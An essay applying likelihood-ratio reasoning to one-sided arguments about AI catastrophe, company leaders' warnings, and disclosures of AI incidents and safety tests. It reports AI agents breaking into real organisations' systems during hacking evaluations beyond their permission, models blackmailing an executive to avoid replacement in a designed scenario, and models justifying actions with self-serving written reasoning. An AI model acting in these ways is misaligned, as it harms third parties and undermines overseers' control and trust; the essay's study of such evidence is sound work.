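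A natural answer is that physicists learned the result of the calculation. Suppose a physicist thought the calculation was certain to match the observation if the theory was true, and had a 1 in 20 chance of matching by luck if it was false. Learning that it matched would then have a likelihood ratio of 20 in favour of the theory. The reporting rule also matters. If a theorist tried 20 theories of this kind and would have published any that matched, the chance of at least one match would be 64% even if all 20 were false. A published match would then have a ratio of only about 1.6 in favour of one of them being true, even if a true theory were certain to match.

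A reader who already knew both the facts and the connections can still learn from what the argument leaves out. Suppose the reader thinks the claim is 50% likely to be true, and that a strong supporting fact they haven't heard has a 50% chance of existing if the claim is true and a 20% chance if it is false. If an advocate who would certainly have known and used such a fact offers only familiar points, the probability of the claim falls to 0.5/(0.5 + 0.8), or 38%.

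Advocates can also remind people of facts they know but have neglected. This can correct a mistake, but an advocate will bring up only the facts that favor one side, so the reader should also review the facts that favor the other. A reader who had already weighed everything and could have predicted the advocate's whole case should not change their mind.

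## How far should a one-sided case about AI catastrophe move a reader?

Most people encounter the question of whether artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe through books and essays that argue for one answer. The writers may have weighed all the evidence before reaching that answer, like the curious inquirer at the auction of boxes, but a reader who sees only the finished case can't easily tell whether they did.

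Two cases from 2025 are developed enough to examine. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who invented the clever arguer, and Nate Soares warn in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superhuman AI would kill everyone. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor instead describe AI as a tool that people can keep under control without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs.

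### The case for danger

Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and Soares is its president. A reviewer for Lawfare quotes their central claim that if anyone builds artificial superintelligence with anything like today's techniques and understanding, everyone on Earth will die. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), they expect people to lose control of superhuman AI by default.

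The case relies partly on how engineers make AI systems. They arrange billions of numbers in a mathematical structure, and an automatic training process adjusts the numbers until the system performs well. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore call these systems "grown, not crafted." The case also relies on the companies' ambitions. MIRI's *The Problem* points out that the leading companies say they want AI that can do anything a human can. Finally, the case relies on the speed of progress. By 2025, AI systems were drafting legal briefs and solving advanced maths problems, while two years earlier they had struggled with basic reasoning.

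All of this would be public whether or not superintelligence would be lethal. Engineers who disagree about the danger describe training in the same way, and companies advertise their goals and successes to investors and customers. The reporting factor is therefore close to 1, and a reader who didn't know these facts can update on them directly. Reports of progress need some caution, because companies publicise successes more readily than failures, so the public record favours successes even before an author selects from it.

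Historical comparisons are easier to select. Lawfare's reviewer argues that superintelligence is possible by noting that aeroplanes, nuclear weapons and rockets also once seemed unattainable, although physics permitted them. Physics also permits commercial fusion power, which people have expected for decades but nobody has delivered. Writers can find more examples of either kind, so a long list is weak evidence unless the reader knows how many examples the writer had to choose from.

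The book's argument doesn't use the long delays between earlier inventions and their effects on the economy, which are central to Narayanan and Kapoor's case. It also gives little weight to the fact that today's AI systems mostly do roughly what their users ask. Yudkowsky and Soares would reply that good behaviour in a system too weak to take over shows little about how a system that could take over would behave. They may be right, but a reader needs to know how today's systems behave to judge that reply.

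Yudkowsky and Soares say in an online supplement, *Resources for Introduction*, that they wrote the book to stand on its own and to cover their entire core argument. So a reader can treat the list of points as finished, as when the arguer at the auction says "Therefore", and ask whether it is weaker than expected. Some critics think it is. Collier, in *More Was Possible*, finds premises that the book doesn't fully explain. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, say the book lacks the wealth of evidence a reader would expect from its title. These three run an AI company, and they begin by mentioning critics who tell them their work will destroy the world. They have a motive to find the book weak, but anyone who reads it can check their complaint.

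How much a lack of evidence should count against the case depends on what evidence could exist. Nobody has built a superintelligence, so we would have no direct observations of one whether it would be lethal or harmless. The lack of direct evidence therefore has a likelihood ratio near 1. But researchers can already test some of the intermediate claims, such as whether training gives a system the goals its developers intended, so weak evidence for those claims would count more against the case.

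The book's confident tone is poor evidence too. In his review on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander describes a disagreement among people who worry about AI over whether to sound moderate or alarming. He thinks both groups are sincere, and notes that each also believes its message is better public relations. MIRI thinks the public is tired of cautious language, so it would probably have chosen a blunt title even if its arguments were somewhat weaker.

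### The case for normality

Narayanan and Kapoor count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so they don't expect AI's effects to be small. They expect the largest effects to take decades, because better AI methods matter only after companies turn them into products and people and organisations learn to use those products, and each stage has its own limits on how fast it can happen.

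Historians recorded the slow spread of earlier technologies long before anyone argued about superintelligence, so that record would be public whichever side of the argument was right. Which history a writer compares AI to depends more on what the writer already believes. Narayanan and Kapoor remark that people with utopian or dystopian visions of AI tend to treat it as something like a separate species, which suggests a very different historical comparison.

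*AI as Normal Technology* also reports the gap between what a model can do in tests and what a product can do for its users. Narayanan says in his slides of the same title that evaluating a model doesn't show whether products are useful. Customers would discover unreliable products anyway, so this gap would probably become public too.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) report a newer finding from their own research. Expert reviewers rejected research papers written by leading AI agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. How far this report should move a reader depends partly on whether they would have publicised a success as readily. They plan to repeat such tests regularly with better models. If they publish every result, their later reports will be like the coin flips that a speaker chose before seeing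 how they landed, with a reporting factor of 1. The choice of task will still matter, because they picked open-ended research and say themselves that AI has made rapid progress on tasks where success is easy to verify.

Narayanan and Kapoor warn readers that their 2025 essay states a worldview and doesn't answer counterarguments point by point. They also don't try to describe what would come after the advanced but controllable AI they envisage. Readers need other sources to learn what would happen if AI did surpass people at everything, or to get a full account of the progress on verifiable tasks.

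The essay also omits the 2026 attack on the software company Hugging Face by a swarm of OpenAI's agents, but the essay appeared in April 2025, so this omission is no evidence against its case.

Their later statements are more conditional. In July, Narayanan (2026) wrote in *What will be left for us to work on?* that the framework is correct "unless and until" there is some discontinuity, such as one from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. In November, Kapoor and colleagues said they take recursive self-improvement seriously and announced a non-profit research organisation, STABL, that will measure progress towards it.

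The two cases largely answer different questions. Yudkowsky and Soares describe what would happen if someone built a superintelligence. Narayanan and Kapoor predict how AI will develop in the foreseeable future, and they consider the usual concept of superintelligence incoherent. AI could behave like a normal technology for decades, and a superintelligence built later could still be lethal.

A reader can keep the two questions apart by giving each its own probability. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that someone will build a superintelligence this century and a 50% chance that it would cause a catastrophe, so the overall risk is 10%. (Every probability in this section is an illustration unless it comes from a named source.) If Narayanan and Kapoor's case halves the first figure, the second should stay at 50%, and the overall risk falls to 5%. If Yudkowsky and Soares's case then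 raises the second figure to 75%, the overall risk rises to 7.5%.

### Who looked for the arguments?

In a sceptical essay about AI risk, the forecaster Nuño Sempere pointed out that people had searched much harder for arguments that AI is dangerous than for arguments that it isn't. If a reader finds better arguments for danger, that may be because more effort went into looking for them.

The economist Philip Trammell describes a different filter in an essay quoted at length in *But Have They Engaged With The Arguments?* (Noosphere89, 2025). People who encounter an unusual claim hear a first round of arguments. How compelling the arguments seem depends on their true strength plus some random error. People who aren't persuaded leave, and the rest go on to the next round. After a few rounds, most people who know the arguments well believe the claim, and this can happen even if it is false.

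Suppose a case has five steps, 70% of the people who hear any one step accept it, and those who reject a step stop listening. Of 1,000 people who start, 240 reach the fifth step and 168 accept it. So 70% of those who heard the whole case believe the conclusion, but if all 1,000 had been made to listen to the end, only 17% would have believed it. Every sceptic rejected a step that most listeners accept. Trammell points out that this makes believers feel very secure, since each sceptic's objection looks wrong to almost everyone who knows the reply.

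To see how much evidence this removes, suppose that people accept each step 70% of the time if the conclusion is true and 60% if it is false. Learning that a randomly chosen person heard all five steps and accepted every one has a likelihood ratio of about 2.2, but learning that someone who reached the fifth step accepted it has a ratio of only 1.17. Agreement among experts on an argument is weaker evidence if the people who doubted it never became experts.

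A commenter called Raemon replied that the quality of the objections matters too. He had held back from fully accepting arguments about AI risk because he could imagine clever arguments convincing him of something false. Over four years, he read the critics and found that they didn't seem to understand the main points, which made him trust the arguments more. He said some recent critics had engaged with most of the real points but hadn't changed his mind about the danger. Noosphere89 agreed that bad criticism is some evidence for a claim, but thought the filter so strong that arguments can provide only limited evidence.

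Raemon's observation would be good evidence if able people had tried hard to refute the claim and failed, but weaker if, as Sempere complained, few of them had tried. Trammell's filter would also lead a believer to judge most objections to be poor, even sound ones. Raemon could reduce this problem by asking people outside both camps to judge the exchanges.

Another writer, 1a3orn, suggested that a weak early step can protect the rest of a belief system. People who would have found flaws in the later steps give up before reaching them, much as an implausible email helps a scammer find the most gullible recipients. An abrasive leader can have the same effect, because fewer critics bother to read the work and the leader's followers notice that nobody has refuted it. 1a3orn stressed that this can happen without anyone intending it.

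Sceptics can also filter themselves out. Salvaggio (2025), in *The AI Safety Debate Needs AI Skeptics*, compares attending a conference on the threats from advanced AI to attending a service for someone else's faith. People who feel that way may stop going, so the other participants never hear their objections. Similarly, someone who becomes convinced of the danger may stop reading sceptical newsletters, leaving them with a more sceptical audience.

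The search for arguments may be less unequal in 2026 than it was, because sceptics have become more organised. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, say their essay quickly became the most influential thing either had done, and that they responded by spending more time on the subject. They plan to publish a book in 2027. AI as Normal Technology's *At a glance* page lists several of their group's projects on evaluating AI, and STABL will add to these. Other sceptics work separately. The pseudonymous segyges, for example, collects essays by different critics in *Against doom and pause AI* and tries to choose ones that don't overlap.

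However, more of this work concerns how AI will affect society than whether a superintelligence would be safe. Kapoor and colleagues still describe a "sparsity of thinking" among people who take both AI's potential and the obstacles to its effects seriously. In Mounk's *Dan Williams on Why AI (Probably) Won’t Kill Us*, the philosopher Dan Williams expects a technological revolution at least as large as the Industrial Revolution, in a much shorter time. So the imbalance has probably shrunk more on how suddenly AI will change the world than on the question Yudkowsky and Soares ask. A firmer answer would require counting the people and money on each side.

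AI companies could pay for a lot of sceptical argument, but they and their allies may prefer other methods. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *AI #189* in October 2026 that the main strategy against the growing concern was to attack anyone associated with AI safety. Mowshowitz is himself worried about AI and may notice such attacks more than good objections. Even if he is right, the attacks suggest a shortage of better arguments only if the attackers would have used better arguments if they had them. They might expect personal attacks to work better in a political fight.

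Readers also choose which cases to pass on. *AI is not normal technology* (2026), a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, suggests that their essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true, a wish the reply's author admits to sharing. Frightening stories can spread easily too, so popularity is poor evidence for either case.

### A two-sided update

Suppose a reader who can't assess the arguments in detail starts with a 10% probability that the danger is real, then comes across an impressive case that it is. Many able people have looked for such a case, so suppose one this good would appear with probability 0.95 if the danger is real and 0.8 if it isn't. The likelihood ratio is 0.95/0.8, or about 1.19, which raises the reader's probability to about 12%.

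Suppose the reader then finds an equally impressive rival case, and that a rival this good would appear with probability 0.6 if the danger is real and 0.95 if it isn't. The likelihood ratio is about 0.63, which lowers the probability of catastrophe to about 8%. The likelihood ratios for the two cases multiply to 0.75, so a reader who started at 50% would finish at 43%.

The table varies the inputs. Each pair gives the probability that the case would appear if the danger is real, followed by the probability if it isn't.

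| Case for danger | Rival case | After the case for danger | After both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95, 0.8 | 0.6, 0.95 | 11.7% | 7.7% |
| 0.95, 0.4 | 0.6, 0.95 | 20.9% | 14.3% |
| 0.95, 0.8 | 0.9, 0.95 | 11.7% | 11.1% |
| 0.95, 0.8 | 0.2, 0.95 | 11.7% | 2.7% |

The result depends mainly on how likely a good case is to appear for the wrong side. If people could rarely construct an impressive case for a danger that wasn't real, as in the second row, the first case should double the reader's probability. If clever sceptics could nearly always produce a reassuring case, as in the third row, the rival case hardly matters. Nobody has measured these chances for arguments about AI catastrophe. Experiments on how often arguers persuade people of false answers give only a rough idea, because they tested much simpler questions.

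Sempere's concern also affects what a reader should conclude if no good rival appears. With the figures in the first row, the probability that no good rival appears is 0.4 if the danger is real and 0.05 if it isn't. That likelihood ratio of 8 would raise the probability that the danger is real from 12% to 51%. But those figures assume that many capable sceptics were looking. If so few were looking that a good rival would appear with probability 0.1 if the danger is real and 0.2 if it isn't, the absence of one would raise the probability only to 13%.

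The calculation assumes that the two cases are independent given whether the danger is real, but a strong case for danger may provoke a strong reply. Narayanan and Kapoor present their essay as an alternative to the view of AI as a potential superintelligence, so it might not have existed without earlier warnings. Suppose that after a strong case for danger appears, a good rival case follows with probability 0.8 if the danger is real and 0.97 if it isn't. The rival's ratio is then 0.82, and the reader finishes at 9.8%, almost exactly where they started.

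### A warning from a company leader

Leaders of AI companies know things that outsiders don't, and they also have a lot to gain or lose from what the public believes. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, called for the industry to improve its models more slowly. His two reasons were that AI had begun to speed up AI development and that OpenAI's agents had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. He worried that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet.

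Under his plan, companies would first give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. Companies in democratic countries would then coordinate on safety standards and speed, and finally governments would seek a global agreement.

Someone in his position may issue a warning because he believes it or because he benefits from it. Suppose the probability that a company leader privately believes the danger is serious is 0.7 if it is and 0.3 if it isn't. If a warning hurts the company, suppose that leaders who believe in the danger issue one 50% of the time, and leaders who don't believe in it issue one 5% of the time. If a warning helps the company, suppose the figures are 90% and 60%.

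The probability of a costly warning is then 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.365 if the danger is serious, and 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.185 if it isn't. The ratio is about 2. The table also covers reassurances, assuming that leaders who don't believe in the danger are as willing to reassure people as believers are to warn them.

| Statement | Likelihood ratio for danger | Probability, starting from 10% |
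|---|---|---|
| Warning that costs the speaker | 1.97 | 18.0% |
| Warning that serves the speaker | 1.17 | 11.5% |
| Reassurance that serves the speaker | 0.85 | 8.6% |
| Reassurance that costs the speaker | 0.51 | 5.3% |

Sincere leaders can be wrong, so even perfect proof that the speaker was sincere would give a likelihood ratio of only 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3. That would raise the probability from 10% to 21%.

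There is some evidence that Amodei's warning had drawbacks for him and Anthropic. Before anyone required it to, Anthropic committed to accepting embedded evaluators who would check its practices and report incidents. In his November follow-up, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says that Anthropic has begun working with them. He also says the company has many times given up revenue or substantial parts of its commercial lead for its mission, although this is his own account. The warning also drew political opposition. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown and that China's leader, Xi Jinping, called the proposal a "Cold War playbook".

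Amodei had also changed his position, so his warning is more informative than if he had repeated an old one. He had written about AI's risks for years, but he says slowing down made little sense in 2023 because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about alignment, the problem of making AI behave as intended.

The evidence that alarm serves Amodei is also substantial. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reports that Anthropic has confidentially filed a draft of the paperwork required to sell shares to the public in the US. A warning about how powerful AI has become may impress investors. Quartz's writer described an earlier Amodei essay, from January 2026, as partly a "positioning statement".

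Amodei's explanation of his strategy also supports this reading. He says that many of the thousands of people Anthropic has recruited joined because of its responsible practices, and that customers and the media sometimes respond similarly. A reputation for caution is therefore commercially useful. He also wrote in September that a coordinated slowdown would give developers time for safety work without giving up commercial advantage. So Anthropic may have given something up by having the evaluators, but he designed the slowdown so that the company wouldn't fall behind commercially.

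A company's private conduct can help a reader choose between these readings. In October 2026, Mowshowitz's *AI #191* discussed a leaked draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress and described it as similar to the FRONTIER Act but weaker. A company that publicly demands caution and privately seeks weaker rules looks less sincere, though it might promote a weaker bill because it thinks a stronger one can't pass. Mowshowitz thought Amodei's later response was better than the company's first explanations but still found the situation troubling. In November, Amodei proposed legislation that would require audits and embedded evaluators and set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. If Anthropic keeps supporting those terms when Congress negotiates, that will be better evidence of its sincerity than either essay.

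A reader who thinks the two readings are equally likely should average the chances of a warning before dividing them. That gives a likelihood ratio of about 1.34 and raises the probability from 10% to 13%. The essay's plan needs no such discount, because readers can assess it directly. Alberto does this, and accepts Amodei's stated worries because he thinks he can find flaws in the plan without questioning the motives behind it.

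Several other leaders supported the warning, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Multiplying in a separate likelihood ratio for each would be a mistake, because they saw the same events, responded to the same essay and run companies with some of the same interests. Musk's support consisted of three words. Altman's is more informative, because he promised that OpenAI would also accept embedded evaluators.

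Employees who resign to warn the public usually make a clearer sacrifice. Alberto thinks the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, helped bring safety concerns into the mainstream. But suppose AI companies have 5,000 employees, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of resigning with a public warning this year even if the danger is small. The chance that at least one does so is over 99%. A single resignation is therefore almost no evidence of danger by itself, however sincere the person is. The number of resignations and anything the employees reveal can be much more informative.

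### A reassurance from a company leader

Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, rejected a coordinated slowdown a few days after Amodei's essay. According to Business Standard's *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls*, he argued that individual labs have the responsibility and the incentive to slow down when safety requires it, because users won't want agents that disregard their instructions and companies are liable for the harm their systems cause. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown*, places him closer to Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, who has said AI companies should "run as fast as they can."

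This reassurance may also serve the speaker. Barmann interprets it in *You Know Who Doesn't Want the AI Race to Slow Down* (2026) as an attempt to stop anything from hindering Meta while it catches up with its competitors. Huang's company sells the chips that AI developers need, so he benefits when they build faster. With the figures in the table, a warning and a reassurance that both serve their speakers cancel out, and the reader's estimate returns to 10%.

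Some of what Zuckerberg said could put Meta at a disadvantage. He supported the use of independent evaluators, and said Meta had committed to devoting most of its computing resources to products for people rather than to "racing towards recursive self-improvement". If Meta keeps that commitment, it gives up one way of overtaking its rivals, though it gives up less if it didn't expect to win that race anyway.

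Zuckerberg and Amodei also disagree less about the danger than the headlines suggest. Zuckerberg accepts that a lab should sometimes slow down for safety. ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026) reports that he thinks each company should be responsible for the safety of its own technology. His statement is therefore mainly evidence of whether he wants coordination, and only weak evidence of how likely a catastrophe is.

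Readers can assess his argument about incentives whatever his motives. It is strongest for harms that customers notice and companies can afford to pay for. A customer may never learn what a model did during a company's internal tests. The damage from a catastrophe could exceed everything the company owns, in which case liability would give the company too little reason to prevent it.

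## What do AI incident disclosures, safety tests and surveys show beyond their content?

In the summer of 2026, the public learned that models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google had entered outside organisations' computer systems during tests of their hacking skills. All four companies had used the same testing firm, Irregular. The incidents were similar, but they became public by different routes, and each route supports different conclusions about incidents that nobody has disclosed. (Figures in this section without a named source are illustrations.)

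### Who knew, and when

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company began reviewing past test runs of its Claude models on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its agents' attack on Hugging Face. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and by the next day had found three incidents, spread over six runs. It notified Irregular and the three affected organisations on 27 July and told the public on 30 July. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular had known that the test machines could access the internet. The two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to reach hadn't noticed the intrusions.

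OpenAI (2026) says Irregular notified it on 29 July of an incident involving its models. OpenAI published an account on 4 August. Meta also disclosed a breach that summer.

Google said nothing publicly until 18 September, when it confirmed a Wall Street Journal story that a Gemini model had entered three companies' systems in May. According to Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL's Gemini Breached Three Real Companies During Cybersecurity Test, Says Report*, Irregular told Google at the end of July, and Google disclosed the incidents only after the Journal contacted it. In The Brussels Times' *Google's Gemini accessed three external computers guessing login credentials during test*, Google says it detected the incidents in July and opened an investigation. On either account, Google had known of the incidents for about seven weeks when it confirmed the story.

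| Company | How it learned | When it told the public | Search of past runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Its own search, 23–24 July | 30 July | 141,006 runs, and later about 481 million transcripts |
| OpenAI | From Irregular, 29 July | 4 August | Its August account relies on Irregular's audit |
| Google | From Irregular, late July | 18 September, after a newspaper asked | It reported an investigation but gave no number of runs |

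Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, reports that Irregular notified the relevant developers in late July. By Anthropic's account, however, Anthropic was the one that told Irregular, and Irregular notified OpenAI two days later. One disclosure seems to have prompted the searches that led to the next. A burst of announcements can therefore come from a burst of searching, even if the incidents happened months apart.

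### One fault, several incidents

Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* says that all the disclosures refer to the same underlying issue and are "not materially separate incidents". It traces the issue to one test scenario, in which a fictional company's name happened to match a real web address. Constantin argues that one faulty test environment points to a problem with managing a supplier, whereas four laboratories separately losing control of their models would have been evidence of what the models can do.

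The four companies' announcements provide little more than one observation of how often test environments are left open, because the companies shared a supplier. But they provide several observations of what models do in an open environment, because each company's model acted separately.

Irregular's account also conflicts with Anthropic's, which says each of its three incidents involved a different fictional scenario. In The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over 'spin' in AI hacking postmortem*, the computer scientist Alan Woodward objects that a shared root cause is not the same as a single incident. He adds that an outside reader can't falsify anything in Irregular's post.

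The post doesn't give the total number of incidents. Irregular says only that they occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 "advanced simulations", without saying how many of those it ran. There were fewer than five incidents if it ran 50,000, but there could have been nearly a hundred if it ran a million.

Irregular also says it timed the post to follow public comments from all relevant customers. When The Record covered the post in August, only Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had commented, so readers had no reason to expect a fourth company. But Irregular's statement that all relevant customers had commented is itself a report, and its value depends on who decides which customers are relevant.

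### What remains undisclosed

Google notified the three companies and the federal authorities about the incidents, but told the Journal that public disclosure wasn't required because the model had caused no harm and had stopped each time it recognised a real company. That is in effect Google's rule for public reporting, so its public silence means either that nothing happened or that something happened which it judged harmless.

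Economists' disclosure games, in which silence comes to mean bad news, assume the audience knows the source has something to disclose, but here the audience didn't know that. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 30% chance that a fifth company has had a similar incident, and the company has said nothing for seven weeks. If companies disclose such incidents within that time 90% of the time, silence lowers the probability to about 4%. If they do so only half the time, it falls only to about 18%. Google's seven weeks of silence are a reason to move towards 18%.

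A company that searches its records can also find incidents that nobody had noticed, while a journalist can usually expose only what somebody already knows. So even after Google's confirmation, there could still be undisclosed cases that the company knew about and judged too minor to announce, or that it never looked for. Anthropic's search reduced the number of cases it hadn't looked for, but the search wasn't complete.

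Anthropic later disclosed that its first search, which found three incidents, had missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth. The company found those transcripts in August while assembling material for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. The fourth incident was from January, but in July the company had dated its earliest incidents to April.

The company then searched about 481 million transcripts. An automatic first stage flagged 9.2 million of them, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents again and no others "of similar or worse severity". This is some evidence that the search works, because a search that caught only half of such incidents would find all four just one time in 16. But the company already knew about these four when it designed the search, and an unfamiliar kind of incident might be harder to catch. The reported result also doesn't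 cover milder incidents.

In a letter to Amodei, the Office of Representative Casar (2026) complained that Anthropic had not said how many times in the past year an internally deployed model had acted outside its authorised container. That count would help outsiders more than another detailed account of a single incident.

### A model's explanation is also a report

Anthropic first said that its models had attacked real systems because they believed the systems were part of the exercise. Its evidence was the models' written reasoning, in which they repeatedly described the internet as a simulation. Anthropic now says it shouldn't have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said it believed.

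A model's written reasoning is a report from a source whose protocol is unknown. If a model writes "this is a simulation" whenever that would justify carrying on, the sentence is weak evidence of what the model had seen. Anthropic tested this with Mythos 5, the model in the case that worried the company most. It showed separate copies of the model the same computer outputs without the rest of the run, and these copies were much more likely to read the outputs as signs of a real system. Anthropic also reran the model from points in the original record, with clearer signs that the system was real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often but still took offensive actions, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

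In July, Anthropic reported that its newest model stopped when it recognised that a target was real. In similar experiments, researchers reran that model from points in the same record, and it continued the attack in most reruns, so the reassuring original outcome may have been luck.

Google likewise says that Gemini stopped in all three of its cases and "acted appropriately". If a careful model stops 90% of the time and a careless one 30%, one stop is three times as likely from the careful model, and three independent stops are 27 times as likely. That would be good evidence if there were no other cases. If Google found them by looking for intrusions that had ended quickly, or if other runs remain unexamined, the ratio would be lower. Rerunning Gemini from the same points would give a better estimate of how often it stops.

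### Ten runs out of 122

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, disclosed the number of test runs along with its incident. On 28 July, its security staff noticed unusual data transfers during a test in which AI agents had to break into simulated networks. They stopped the test within about an hour and then reviewed every run. AISI's *Incident Report* says that 10 of the 122 runs contained a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations. The most serious attempts failed, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

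Ten out of 122 is about 8%, but the rate differed greatly between models.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% |

The overall figure depends on how many runs AISI gave each model. It also treats the runs as independent trials, which they weren't entirely. One agent left public messages and materials for others working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used them. Connected runs provide less information about a model's tendencies than the same number of independent runs would.

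The conditions were also far from ordinary use. To measure the most the models could do, AISI had given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, filters that block dangerous activity. The agents' task was to attack something, and nobody had told them what they could not use the internet for. In some runs, faulty instructions also led the agent to think that no permitted solution existed, although some agents misbehaved even with correct instructions. AISI says it can't yet tell how likely such behaviour is in other contexts. Multiplying 8% by the number of people using chatbots would give a meaningless figure.

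The rate doesn't transfer easily to other tests either. Six of the 141,006 runs in Anthropic's first search contained an intrusion, or about one in 23,500. AISI's rate is nearly 2,000 times higher, but it covers runs of one difficult task with the internet deliberately open, while Anthropic counted every run in which it thought Claude could have obtained internet access, whatever the task. The classifiers were off in Anthropic's incidents too, though the models still had their safety training.

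AISI described these 122 runs because they had set off an alarm, so the incident rate in them may be higher than in its tests overall. If a testing body ran 50 tests of this size and had incidents in 10 runs of one test and none in the other 49 tests, the rate would be 8% in that test but 0.16% (10 in 6,100) across all 50. AISI says its other tests already had tighter network controls, so they are not directly comparable, but it is also auditing past tests for similar behaviour that nobody noticed. Publishing the results of that audit, including the number of runs without incidents, would show how unusual this test was.

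The result of 10 out of 122 is still informative. AISI can show that the behaviour happened repeatedly under stated conditions, and other researchers can see how much changes if they turn the classifiers back on, restrict the internet or correct the instructions. Readers can conclude much less from Irregular's figure of "fewer than 1 in 10,000", though it sounds more reassuring.

### Scenarios designed to find misbehaviour

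The designers of AISI's test hadn't anticipated what the agents did, but other researchers have set out to produce misbehaviour. For *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Anthropic researchers put 16 models from several developers to work in fictional companies. In the best-known scenario, a model that handles company email discovers that an executive plans to replace it and is having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash resorted to blackmail in 96% of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did so in 80%. The researchers had removed the more obvious alternatives to blackmail, and said they knew of no such case in real use.

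The 96% is the rate within one scenario. It doesn't show how many other scenarios would have produced a much lower rate, or how much searching it took to find this one. Suppose a model blackmails people in only 1% of the scenarios a team might think of, but does so almost every time in those. A team that tries 10 scenarios has about a 10% chance of finding one, while a team that tries 300 has a 95% chance. Either team could truthfully publish the same high rate if it found one, so readers would need to know the number of attempts to judge whether such scenarios are common or rare.

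The search can also inflate the measured rate if researchers use the same runs to choose a scenario and to measure it. Suppose a model misbehaves 20% of the time in every scenario, and a team runs each of 300 scenarios ten times. There is an 85% chance that at least one scenario will show misbehaviour in six or more of its ten runs. Fresh runs of that scenario would correct the measured rate to about 20%, but would still not show how often people encounter anything like it.

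Researchers at AISI, led by Christopher Summerfield, criticised this kind of work in *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025). They compared studies of AI scheming to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. They argued that both fields relied too much on striking anecdotes, interpreted behaviour too readily in human terms, and lacked proper controls and a clear theory of what they were testing.

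One reply is that these demonstrations aren't meant to measure how common the behaviour is. In a follow-up to *Agentic Misalignment*, Anthropic says the purpose of its case studies is to find "concrete anchor points for otherwise-abstract threat models", so that developers can measure similar failures and build safeguards. A single example refutes the claim that a model never does something, no matter how long it took to find.

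This reply is convincing for claims about what can happen. It doesn't justify using 96% as a forecast, and it doesn't answer the objection about interpretation, because a transcript can show what a model did without showing why. Anthropic made this kind of mistake in July when it read too much into a model's words, although in that case the mistake made the incident look less worrying. Its later experiments, which changed one piece of evidence at a time and reran the model, are closer to the controls Summerfield and his colleagues wanted.

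The events of 2026 are also evidence that deceptive behaviour occurs outside scenarios written by researchers. AISI called its incident the first time it had seen risks around autonomy and deception appear so clearly in the real world without specific prompting. This supports the general concern behind the designed scenarios, but it doesn't confirm the rates found in them, since the agents' task and situation were quite different.

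Selection can also bias comparisons between models. After the incidents, Anthropic built a simulated version of the task in which Mythos 5 had misbehaved. Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions in roughly 80% of runs, versus roughly 30% for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. But even if two models had the same overall tendency to misbehave and differed only in which situations triggered it, the one whose failure inspired the test would usually look worse. A fairer comparison would use situations chosen independently of either model's failures. Anthropic also reports that the newer models did best on a held-out test of biased reasoning, which makes it more likely that they really improved.

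The same caution applies to claims that a published problem has gone away. According to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*, Anthropic claims to have completely removed the behaviour behind the blackmail from its newer models. A model that behaves well in general would pass the old test, but so would a model whose training happened to cover that test and little else. If both pass 99% of the time, the result can't distinguish them, but tests using new scenarios could.

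### Reassuring results that a developer publishes

Developers also choose whether to publish good news. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded that the risk of the company's models acting on their own in ways that contributed substantially to a later catastrophe was very low but not fully negligible. Anthropic published the report with an internal review and an independent one by METR, and called the exercise practice for obligations it might take on in future. If such assessments become compulsory and appear on a fixed schedule, a favourable one will have a reporting factor close to 1, but a voluntary one might have stayed private if its conclusion had been alarming.

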